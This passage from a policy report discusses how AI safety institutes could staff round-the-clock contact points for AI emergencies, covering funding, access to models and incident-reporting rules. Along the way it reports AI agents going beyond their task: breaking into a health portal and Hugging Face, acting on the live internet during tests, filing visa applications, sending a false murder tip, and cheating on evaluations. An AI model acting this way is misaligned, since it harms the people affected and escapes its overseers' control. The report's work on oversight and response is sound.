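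Reading those records is the closest the Network has publicly come to emergency work. After a break-in, someone would have to read similar records to find out what the agent was trying to do, and six institutes have practised dividing that job among themselves.

### How much the tests show about speed

The weeks or months from start to publication somewhat overstate how long the institutes would need in an emergency, because much of that time goes into translation, checking and writing for the public, which nobody would do then. Single institutes have also worked much faster. In April 2026, the UK institute published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos model six days after the company announced it, and its testers recently took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, according to The Indian Express.

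In both of those jobs, the testers already had the model when they started. The joint exercises were easier still, because the institutes chose the models and tasks themselves and could rerun a failed test. They had no unexpected calls to answer, and no one was being harmed while they compared results. The exercises therefore provide a good deal of evidence about whether the institutes can agree on a method, but almost none about whether they could agree on an answer by the next morning.

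The French institute has published advice that would help with this. According to the AI Security Institute's summary, evaluators with limited time should first establish which decision their work will inform and which results would change it, then run light tests to see whether there is anything to investigate further. The paper is about scarce resources in general, but a duty officer's expert could follow the same steps.

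### Staff, money and access to models

The UK institute had about 100 employees and £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding in May 2026. That sum seems to cover several years, so comparing it with the US institute's annual $10 million would exaggerate the gap. The Associated Press's ratio of eight to one is fairer, but still shows a very large difference between the two members with the closest ties to the biggest developers. The gap was not inevitable, since in 2024 the Biden administration asked Congress for an extra $47.7 million for the US institute and related work on AI research, standards and testing, according to CSIS.

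Recent figures for the other members are harder to find. In late 2024, CSIS put most annual budgets at around $10 million and the staff of the more established institutes at 20 to 30, mostly technical experts. It expected the EU's safety unit to have about 50 people. Canada had pledged C$50 million for its institute without stating over how many years. These numbers are two years old, and several of the institutes had barely opened at the time.

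The division of work in the joint tests is a more direct guide to whom a contact point could ask for help. The counts below come from Adan and colleagues.

| Member | Joint tests led, wholly or in part | Joint tests in which it is known to have run models |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 |
| European Union | 0 | 1 |
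| France | 0 | 1 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 |

A low number does not prove that an institute lacks the ability. The American figure is low mostly because the American institute missed the third exercise and played a small part in the second. The published reports may also leave out some of the participants' work, and Canada may have chosen to concentrate on languages and analysis. Kenya's case is more worrying. Its institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud and impersonation for the third exercise, but Singapore ran them. Adan and colleagues found that the Kenyan institute has a permanent team and a mandate for several years but no publicly documented computing power of its own. If Kenya received an alert about a model, it might be unable to check the sender's claims about what the model could do.

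Access to models is even less equal. In April 2026, the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to test Mythos. Such access is voluntary and can stop. Britain's pre-release access was interrupted in 2026. Even with access, the UK institute does not learn how companies train their leading models, and it has no regulatory power to demand an explanation.

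So at most two or three of the institutes receiving an alert about an unreleased model would have seen the model. The others could test a similar model or ask colleagues at an institute that had seen it, but the answers would depend on what the institutes have agreed to share.

### Agreements between pairs of institutes

Many of these agreements are bilateral. The United States and Britain signed a memorandum in April 2024. By that autumn, according to CSIS, Britain also had partnerships with Canada and France, and the US institute was holding a dialogue with the EU's AI Office. The US-British agreement soon led the two institutes to exchange findings about a company's unreleased product, which is harder than comparing results on a model that anyone can download. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) records that in November 2024 they shared the results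 of separate tests they had run on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

The memorandum between Britain and Australia is more recent; ministers signed it in Canberra on 25 May 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The two institutes are to share what they learn about what the most advanced models can do, including how attackers could use the models and how the models could strengthen defences. They will also share research findings and work together on good practice in testing, and they may exchange staff.

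The British government's announcement doesn't mention incidents, alerts or contact outside office hours. If the UK institute discovered that a new model could break into a widely used type of network, it could still tell the Australians under the memorandum, as an ordinary exchange about capabilities. But if it learned that an agent was inside an Australian hospital's computers, its staff might have to ask whether the memorandum covered reporting an event and who had to approve the message. They would more likely hand the matter to Britain's cybersecurity or intelligence agencies, which have their own channels to Australia. That might be the right decision, but the institutes should make it in advance.

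The two governments could settle this with a short annex that names a contact on each side, states the hours when each will answer, and lists what staff can pass on without further approval. But ten members form 45 pairs, and negotiating a separate annex for each would take years. Britain, which is a party to four of the agreements above, could instead write one annex with Australia and offer the same text to the other members.

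### Testers are not yet responders

Testing a model and responding to an incident require different skills. Testers choose the question, have access to the model and can repeat an experiment until they trust the result. Responders often start with incomplete logs and without knowing which model is involved, or whether one is. They have to preserve evidence, remove an intruder from, say, a hospital's systems without breaking them, and make decisions before they understand what happened. The three joint tests did not require any of these response skills.

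The UK institute's experience suggests some caution. On 28 July 2026, it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten of those runs an agent took "unsanctioned action on the live internet" against real people and organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. Testing dangerous capabilities carries risks, so the incident does not show that the institute is incompetent. But even the best-funded testers in the Network can lose control of an agent, and they would then have to send an alert about themselves. It would be better if someone else could also send it.

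Working ties have limits too. People who have spent weeks debugging code together will probably trust each other's warnings, which helps when an alert is alarming and poorly documented. But personal contacts cannot replace a duty rota, because a colleague may be asleep or on holiday, or may have left to work for an AI company. The UK institute pays most of its staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many turned down far larger offers to work there, so some will presumably leave.

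A small institute would struggle to staff a proper rota. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, even before holidays and illness. An institute with 20 to 30 staff would need perhaps a fifth of them to cover a telephone that is rarely used.

Supporters of a role for the institutes can fairly reply that the experts can back up an existing duty desk, as Estonia's cybercrime unit does, and that each country can choose its own desk. An expert called at home would have to answer only a few questions: whether a current model could do what the sender describes, what it might do next, which logs to save, and how sure anyone can be. The institutes' knowledge and contacts are most useful here, because the expert can call a counterpart abroad who has tested the same model and knows the same tools.

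For the arrangement to work, each institute would have to keep someone on call with permission to discuss test results at night. Kenya, and any other member that could not run the model itself, would need a promise of help from an institute that could. Two such promises from different governments would be wise, given The Future Society's warning about relying on one partner.

The members could test this with little effort. One institute could send the same set of agent logs to several others on a Friday evening, without warning, and ask each for a one-page judgement by noon on Saturday. Some would probably not reply. Comparing the replies would show whether the shared methods work under a deadline, which the Network has not yet tested in public.

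## How the American and British turn to security affects the network

An institute could answer a surprise test like that only if its government let it share what it knew. In 2025, the American and British governments renamed their institutes and focused them more on national security. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked developers to keep unreleased models from the UK institute until American officials had tested them. Both developments matter for contact points because many early warnings about advanced models would have to come from these two countries.

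### The British institute

The British government's November 2023 announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, gave the institute a remit covering all the risks of AI, "from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the UK AI Security Institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, according to GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*. The government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to ADS Group's *UK AI Security Institute established*. A new criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, would study crimes such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

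The more extreme risks stayed in the British institute's remit. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said the institute's scientists were studying how AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or "undermine human control". Ten days later, the government told Parliament that danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. It also promised to share the institute's research "with our allies", according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025).

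The UK institute, AISI, seems to have dropped less than the announcement suggested. It has since published studies of whether chatbots misinform voters and how AI models persuade people. It therefore still researches misinformation, though perhaps not as a potential emergency.

### The American institute

The Trump administration renamed the US institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. News reports used a third name in October 2026, and the institute's parent agency had adopted it by November, as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The words "super intelligence" come from an executive order of 29 September 2026, and NIST's *Super intelligence* explains that the agency is updating its communications to comply. For now, the order defines the term as the same technologies that federal law already calls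 artificial intelligence, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The third name therefore gives little information about the institute's work.

The tasks NIST lists under this name are more informative. The institute is the industry's main contact in the US government. It signs voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It examines rival countries' systems for backdoors, which are hidden access points an attacker could use. It is also meant to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

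That list omits synthetic content, which was on the agenda when the American government hosted the Network's launch in 2024, and loss of human control, which the British government kept. The wording "such as" does not rule out either subject, and the institute's researchers have written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations. NIST's consortium of outside organisations, which also dropped "safety" from its name in 2026, kept a group on the bias and limitations of generative tools, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*.

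The US institute works on incidents at home. The administration's AI Action Plan, quoted in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), calls for NIST and the institute to help bring AI into incident-response standards and frameworks. According to NIST, the institute published key practices in the autumn of 2026 for incident readiness and response when developers train and evaluate models. American staff are therefore thinking about the kind of escape that the Network's first guidance left out.

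The institute's reasons for staying in the Network are narrower. In February 2026, besides speaking of American values and authoritarian influence, NIST said the institute would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network's discussions and press for approaches based on "gold-standard measurement science". NIST also noted that the members' early consensus reflected many of the institute's efforts. The United States has a solid reason to keep attending, because membership gives it a say in how other governments test American models.

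The American institute has less reason to send alerts, because its tasks include resisting burdensome and unnecessary foreign regulation, and a government that learns of a dangerous fault in an American model might block the model. An official could argue that a temporary block in an emergency is neither burdensome nor unnecessary, but it would be better to settle that argument before an emergency.

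### What closer ties to security agencies change

Intelligence and cybersecurity agencies already handle urgent secret warnings and are unlikely to share them with an office that cannot protect them. An institute with vetted staff and secure computers is therefore more useful in an emergency than an open research laboratory.

Both institutes have moved toward security work. In May 2026, the American institute signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give the American institute models with reduced safeguards or none, and specialists from across the government can take part in the tests. By then, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Some of the UK institute's staff come from the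 intelligence agencies, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The UK institute has also published work with the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity.

If one of these agencies received an alert overnight, it could probably show the details to someone at the institute who understood the model, without waiting for that person to get a clearance.

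Passing a warning on may become harder, though. Once an intelligence agency has classified information, an institute usually needs permission to send it abroad. Britain could warn Australia or Canada through the Five Eyes alliance and still have no approved way to warn Kenya or Singapore. Staff could write an unclassified version, but someone has to be on duty to write it and someone else to approve it. If an AI agent is inside a Kenyan hospital's computers, a short unclassified message within the hour would help more than a full one the next day.

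The UK institute's record since 2025 doesn't show that it has become isolated. It has signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart, and the British government issued a joint statement on AI safety with Germany, which is outside the Network. In April 2026, the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said Britain would work with "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). The institute has also published an account of its own agents' misbehaviour, which a secretive organisation would be unlikely to do. But staff could prepare these agreements and publications over weeks, and the countries Kendall named are close allies, so this is weak evidence of how Britain would treat a secret warning that Kenya needed at once.

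The American record is harder to interpret. The US institute took no part in the third joint test. The results came out a month after the institute was renamed, but much of the work must have been done before then. Later in 2025, the institute hosted the network's members in San Diego.

A security focus can also leave some harms without anyone to assess them. Suppose someone clones a health minister's voice and uses it to tell parents in three countries to stop giving their children a common medicine. This could kill people within days, so it would be an AI emergency, but it involves no hacking or weapons. The British criminal misuse team might take it on if a crime were involved, while the American institute could reasonably say that it was another agency's job. The contact point would then have no expert to call about the alert. Planners should ask each institute which kinds of emergency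 it would not assess, and find another office for those.

### The access dispute of 2026

In June, before the dispute over access to models, the US government temporarily barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. A member of the House of Lords said in a debate that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to comply, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same debate, a minister pointed out that the UK institute had tested both models before their release.

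Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September to approved partners only, and the UK institute was not among them. It was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. Some British officials suspected that Washington had asked Anthropic to hold the model back but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of the same report.

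Henry de Zoete, the UK institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. He added that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. It cited a senior American official and a person familiar with the matter, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. The official explained that "they're American companies" and that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the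 models.

The official also called this "our policy with every new frontier model". That seems somewhat inconsistent with the British test of Astra, unless American testers had already finished. On that reading, the White House was asking for American testers to go first, which is less drastic than the "ban" some headlines reported. But the UK institute would still lose time, and if the American review lasted until the release date, the institute would lose its pre-release access.

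The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The newspaper credited lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. Spokespeople for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the reported reversal, according to CNA.

Narayan publicly confirmed the next day that the institute was testing "the latest generation of models, including Gemini 4 Argon", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. In the same speech, he said Britain had worked with the US government "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The word "retain" suggests that Britain kept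 its access rather than regained it, and ministers had never confirmed that the institute had lost access beyond Mythos 5.1.

Some of these claims are better supported than others. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", and de Zoete's letter supports this. Reports of the White House request rely on unnamed officials, but the request very probably happened, because the officials come from both governments. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* notes that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg. Nobody has shown that the request was why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, although *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company said it was coordinating with the US government to widen access.

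The reversal is only partly confirmed. Narayan's speech shows that the institute has access to recent models, but the one he named comes from Google, and the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic. The Telegraph is still the main source for the claim that the White House changed its mind and did so because of his lobbying. The institute's list of publications up to 26 October includes no evaluation of Mythos 5.1, though it may be testing the model without having published anything.

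### Britain as an "honest broker"

The dispute was awkward for Burnham, who was at the UN that week offering Britain as an "honest broker" between countries on AI. According to LBC, he wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for the most advanced systems and plans to make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency. Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

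Burnham's proposal covers principles and standards rather than alerts, and it doesn't commit Britain to running a contact network, but it could still help the Network. If other governments trusted Britain to be even-handed, they would be more willing to let its institute keep the directory and organise drills. Discussion at the G20 would also reach governments outside the Network, such as Brazil, India and South Africa, although Kenya and Singapore belong to the Network but not the G20.

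The weak point is Britain's dependence on American companies. When asked how long the new arrangement would last, Narayan said that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". Other members should be equally cautious about relying on Britain, because any British promise to help them judge alerts about American models depends on Britain keeping its own access to those models.

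### Whether one government could stop an alert

The White House's reported reason for holding back models would also apply to alerts. An official who wants to secure American systems before sharing a model could also want to secure them before sharing a warning about an unrepaired weakness. Waiting makes some sense because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely, but it mostly helps attackers if they are already using the weakness in another country.

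The official who could make that decision is close to the US institute. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, has been one of its managers since about April 2026, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites The Information. The administration also planned to move three of the institute's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and the president's science adviser. This could speed up an alert, since the duty officer would be a step or two from someone with the power to approve it, but it would also make an alert easier to stop.

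A stopped alert would be much harder to notice than a withheld model. The British knew that Mythos 5.1 existed because Anthropic had announced it, so they could complain and lobby. They might never learn of a warning that stayed in Washington. An alert could also be held back without anyone ordering it. If British testers found something alarming in an unreleased American model, they might hesitate to tell the other members for fear of losing access to the next model.

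Still, governments will probably be readier to share alerts than access to a model with its safeguards removed, which gives the recipient a powerful tool for attack. An alert can be useful even if it gives only the internet addresses an agent is using, the traces it leaves and the accounts to close. The United States also needs such warnings from others, and it is unlikely to keep receiving them if it never sends any.

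The two institutes kept working together during this period. In July 2026, a month after the restrictions on Anthropic's models, they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking abilities. That is encouraging, but Kimi K3 is a Chinese model, so the assessment did not require the US government to share an American company's secrets.

An American order would also leave the other nine members free to speak. A government under attack can describe what it sees from its own logs, without access to the model. Australian officials, for example, disclosed on 23 September that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal in June. Once Australia knew about the intrusion, it could have warned the other members without asking Washington.

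One government probably could not silence a whole contact network, but the United States could delay or block warnings from an American developer or the US institute. These may be the earliest warnings, since a developer can sometimes see its agent misbehaving before the victim notices. The risk would be greater if every alert had to pass through a central office, because the host government could then hold back everyone's alerts. Contact points should therefore send alerts directly to one another, even if Britain keeps the directory.

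Members could also separate alerts from model access in their procedures. The first message would contain only the basic facts and a request, with no test results or instructions for repeating the attack, so a duty officer could send it without a security review. Technical details could follow once officials had cleared them. Before relying on the American contact point, the other members should ask whether its duty officer could send that first message without White House permission.

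## Choosing and staffing the office that answers in each country

A government could plausibly put a duty officer who can send a first message without asking permission in the AI institute, in a national cyber or crisis centre that calls the institute's experts when it needs them, or in a foreign or security ministry. For most of the Network's members, the cyber or crisis centre is probably the best choice because it is the most likely to have someone on duty at all hours. But the choice also depends on whom companies and victims tell when an AI system goes wrong, because an office can't send an alert about an incident it doesn't know about.

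### Who hears about AI incidents first

*AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that after OpenAI discovered its agent had broken into the Australian health data portal, it waited a month to tell the government and then emailed a general public inbox. Nothing suggests that the email went to Australia's AI institute. OpenAI has since apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation. A contact point would have given the company a better place to send its report, though it could not have made the company send it sooner.

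In the United States, by contrast, several offices want to hear from developers. On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website. The next day, the leaders of the White House's Super Intelligence Force, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, declared that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). They called disclosure "not optional", but they did not name an office to receive the reports or a penalty for failing to report.

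A week later, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published voluntary guidance that does name recipients. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits on the task or means of oversight. As National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* summarises the reporting step, a company first meets its legal duties, which include reporting cyber incidents to CISA and law enforcement. It then voluntarily tells the US institute and an NSA centre what the agent did and why. The US institute therefore hears about an incident after CISA and law enforcement, and only if the company is willing to report it.

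The definition also limits which incidents are reported to the institute. Under the guidance, an agent that obeys a criminal is following instructions, so its attack is not a control incident, even if it shuts down a hospital. The hospital might report the attack to CISA, but the institute would learn of it only if someone at CISA decided to pass the report on.

American officials are still working out a permanent arrangement. The task force asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, to design a process for developers' reports (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). On 12 November he was still describing progress on national standards (CNA, *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*). According to MeriTalk (2026), Clayton has said that the task force is considering mandatory reporting, and it has 120 days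 from 4 October, or until 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations. Until then, a foreign government cannot get a reliable answer about which American office will hear first.

The table lists the main reporting rules and proposals as of November 2026. Fischer and Presta describe the state and European laws, and MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) covers the pending federal rule for critical infrastructure.

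| Rule | Who reports what | Deadline | Recipient | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House demand of 9 October | AI companies: incidents involving their models | "Immediately" | No office named | No stated penalty |
| US guidance of 16 October | Organisations that train or test agents: control incidents and near misses | After any reports the law requires | US institute and NSA | Voluntary |
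| US critical infrastructure rule | Operators: substantial cyber incidents and ransom payments | 72 hours for incidents, 24 hours for payments | CISA | Under White House review |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models: critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | State authorities | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | State authorities | Take effect at the start of 2027 |
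| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models: serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | The Commission's AI Office | In force |
| British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Organisations: serious attacks | 24 hours | National authorities | Bill |

Several of these deadlines look short but have rarely applied. Fischer and Presta found that no AI breakout so far had clearly met the definition in the three state laws. A developer could therefore obey all three laws without reporting an agent that had entered a foreign ministry's computers. Congress is considering a 72-hour reporting deadline for the Pentagon's large AI suppliers, according to The Vanguard USA, but that would cover only some developers.

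A deadline also doesn't help when an incident is detected late. In July, one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip about a murder to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, as Hoefer describes. Even with a one-hour deadline running from discovery, the police would have heard from Anthropic only a few days sooner.

Of the jurisdictions in the table, only the European Union has a law that sends developers' reports directly to a member of the Network, the AI Office. OpenAI used this route after its agents hacked Hugging Face. The AI Office judged the report insufficient and opened an investigation, although it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report. The act's definition of a serious incident covers death or injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The Commission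 has said that cybersecurity breaches count too, but its guidance is not binding.

The investigation could make the next developer send a fuller report, or it could make the developer's lawyers hold the report back until they have checked every line. Regulators should investigate bad reports, but a contact point needs the call before the facts are complete. Hoefer notes that a candid account of what engineers knew is also useful to anyone who wants to sue or prosecute the company. American officials seem to share the concern. In November, members of the task force urged agencies to limit companies' legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic-language retelling of a Bloomberg report. It is safest if the office that takes the first call has no part in punishing the caller.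 The Commission could do this by assigning the night telephone to people outside the AI Office's enforcement staff.

Britain's institute does not regulate anyone. If the cyber bill becomes law, the institute will presumably hear about attacks from the authorities that receive the 24-hour reports. Developers whose models it tests may tell it sooner, but only while they are on good terms with it.

Japan's institute has published an "Incident Response Approach Book", which Raunak and Cihon listed as an existing resource, alongside NIST's own guide, for an American workshop in May 2026. So the institute has at least worked on how organisations should respond when AI systems fail. It may not receive incident reports itself, though, and a planner should ask the institute directly whether it does.

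### Where the duty officer should sit

An institute that acts as its country's contact point itself scores best on technical skill and, among the members that have tested models together, probably on trust abroad. It scores badly on availability, because office hours cover only about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year, less than a quarter, and it would miss most calls outside them.

Most institutes also have limited authority. The EU's AI Office can make demands of a developer, but the British and American institutes can only ask. The American institute also lacks a settled chain of command, so a duty officer there might not know whom to alert. Its director lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026, the replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*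 (2026). Two former officials told the news agency that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally.

A cyber or crisis centre is a better place for the telephone. Its staff are used to incomplete reports and to computer owners who don't yet know what has happened. MeriTalk quoted a senior CISA official as saying that the agency uses incident reports to "warn potential targets", which is close to what an AI contact point would do. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, also favours this choice. It recommends building on existing institutions for incident response and warns against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond. The slides are only bullet points and give no evidence, but experience with police contact points supports the same conclusion.

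A cyber centre's main weakness is that it may not recognise an AI emergency that involves no hacking. The visa applications went through a public form, and the State Department said nobody had compromised its systems. The false murder tip did not require a break-in either. CISA's new reporting form, released on 9 November, includes questions about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats. An AI agent that fills in a public form fits none of these well, and a tired officer might decide that the call belongs to another agency. It would help to give officers a one-line instruction to call the institute's expert whenever an AI system may have acted outside its instructions or may be helping someone cause severe harm, whether or not hacking is involved.

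Cyber centres may also be less trusted abroad than the institutes, particularly where they work closely with intelligence agencies. A Kenyan official might hesitate to describe a weakness in a government system to an office with links to American or British intelligence. In such cases, the institute's expert, who is more likely to know someone in the other country's office, could make the follow-up call.

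A foreign or security ministry has the most authority. It can speak for the government, wake a minister and reassure another country that an attack was not deliberate. It may already have a night desk for other crises. But its staff are the least likely to know whether an AI agent could do what a caller describes, and if a technical warning arrives as a diplomatic message, several people may handle it before an engineer reads it.

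The United States is moving towards this third arrangement, at least for reports from its own developers. The Super Intelligence Force can get a company's attention quickly. Clayton said that "we immediately told Anthropic" to help the organisations affected and patch their systems, according to MeriTalk. Other governments should be wary of treating the task force as their American contact. Its head runs the country's intelligence community, which may make those governments reluctant to share details of their own weaknesses. The task force is also new, and nobody has said whether it will have staff to answer calls after it delivers its recommendations.

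Most members should therefore put the duty officer in a national cyber or crisis centre, keep an expert from the institute on call, and list a diplomatic contact as well. The centre should send the first alert itself and tell the ministry at the same time, because waiting for the ministry's approval would defeat the purpose of having an officer on duty at all hours. Participants at NIST's workshop warned that automated attacks and failures of AI agents may develop faster than people can respond, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. If they are right, what the duty officer is authorised to do without asking first matters even more than which office the officer works in.

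Smaller governments may have good reasons to choose differently. If a police desk is the only office with reliable night staff, the police should answer. A country could also let its institute answer during the day and divert calls to the cyber centre at night, though foreign callers should need only one number.

### What is known about the ten members

The table lists a suggested office for each member. The suggestions are judgements based on what each member seems to have, and governments have not appointed these offices to the role. "To confirm" marks a detail that the Network's coordinator should get from the member, because the parent body may have to approve the arrangement. The last column relies mostly on the Council of Europe's 2009 list of contact points for computer crime.

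| Member | Institute | Parent body | Likely duty office | Known round-the-clock capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | National AI institute | To confirm | National cyber centre | Computer crime contact point in 2009 |
| Canada | National AI institute | To confirm | National cyber centre | Computer crime contact point in 2009 |
| European Union | AI Office, including its safety unit | European Commission | A Commission crisis desk separate from the AI Act's enforcers | Not found |
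| France | National institute for AI evaluation and security | To confirm | National cyber centre | Computer crime contact point in 2009, in an office of 55 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | To confirm | National cyber centre | Computer crime contact point in 2009 |
| Kenya | National AI institute | To confirm | Police or national cyber desk, with experts promised by two other members | Not found; in 2025 the Council of Europe planned to help set up a computer crime contact point |
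| Singapore | National AI institute | To confirm | National cyber centre | Computer crime contact point in 2009 |
| South Korea | National AI institute | To confirm | National cyber centre | Computer crime contact point in 2009 |
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | National Cyber Security Centre | Computer crime contact point in 2009 |
| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence | NIST, in the Department of Commerce | CISA, unless the task force chooses another office | Computer crime contact point in 2009, with a lawyer on duty at all times |

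The public record does not show that any of the ten institutes has staff on duty at night. Managers of the offices that took computer crime calls in 2009 would have to decide whether to accept AI alerts, and they might want extra money or a written instruction from a minister.

The American entry is the least certain. CISA already receives cyber reports, the US institute and the NSA receive voluntary reports, and the task force expects to hear about everything. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says NIST is still working on coordination and responsibilities among developers, the organisations that use their models and individual users. The other members don't need to settle that domestic question as long as they have one American number and a promise that whoever answers will call the other US bodies.

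### How many people it takes

Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours of work a year. A full-time employee works about 1,600 hours a year after holidays, sickness and training, so each post needs about 5.5 people. If two people work each shift, so that one can make calls while the other takes notes, the number rises to 11. If ten governments each created a new desk with one person on duty, they would need about 55 staff in total.

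Using an existing desk like Estonia's avoids most of this cost, though its staff would need training, a checklist and a list of numbers. A long AI emergency could also occupy the desk during a wave of ordinary cyberattacks, so the centre should know in advance whom to call in.

An on-call rota suits the institute's experts better than a desk. If six of them took turns carrying a phone for a week at a time, each would be on call for about nine weeks a year and would otherwise do their normal work. If the institute also wanted a backup in case the first person missed a call, each would be on call one week in three. That is a lot to ask, and an institute with 20 staff might struggle to find six people who know enough. The institute would also have to pay them for disturbed weekends, or the best experts would soon try to leave the rota.

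Members could instead share a technical desk across time zones. In December, staff working from nine to five in Canberra, Singapore, London and Washington would together cover all 24 hours of a weekday. In July, there would be a two-hour gap between the end of the working day in Washington and the start in Canberra, so someone would have to start early or finish late. If the American institute declined to take part, Ottawa could fill in because it is in the same time zone as Washington.

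This arrangement would not cover weekends. In December, 5 p.m. on Friday in Washington is 48 hours before 9 a.m. on Monday in Canberra, and nobody would be at work in between. The members would still need an on-call rota for weekends and public holidays. They could share that too, with each institute covering a weekend in turn. With ten members, each would cover about five weekends a year, or about six if only nine took part.

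A shared desk would handle technical questions well but would be a poor substitute for national contact points. A British official could tell a Kenyan hospital what an AI agent was likely to do next, but could not call a Kenyan minister on the government's behalf or order the hospital to disconnect its computers. Some governments would also refuse to let another country's staff read their alerts. Alerts should therefore go directly from one national contact point to another, and the shared desk should advise duty officers who ask for help.

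This combination needs far fewer than 55 new people because each member would use staff who already work at night, and the institutes would share the work of keeping an expert available. Kenya would benefit most, but the British institute's experts would also be off call on some nights.

### A six-month pilot

The members could try this arrangement before committing much money to it. The British institute, as the Network's coordinator, could run the pilot, provided that someone from another member called the British number. The pass marks below are proposals. No treaty or Network document sets them, and the members might reasonably choose others.

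In the first month, each member would name a duty office, a deputy and an expert on call, and state in writing what the duty officer may send abroad without further approval. The coordinator should then ask the largest developers which number they would call in each of the ten countries if one of their agents escaped control there. Under the proposed standard, the network passes if all ten members name an office and every developer gives the right number for each. Australia's experience suggests that the developers will do worse than the members, but the coordinator could give them the right numbers in an afternoon.

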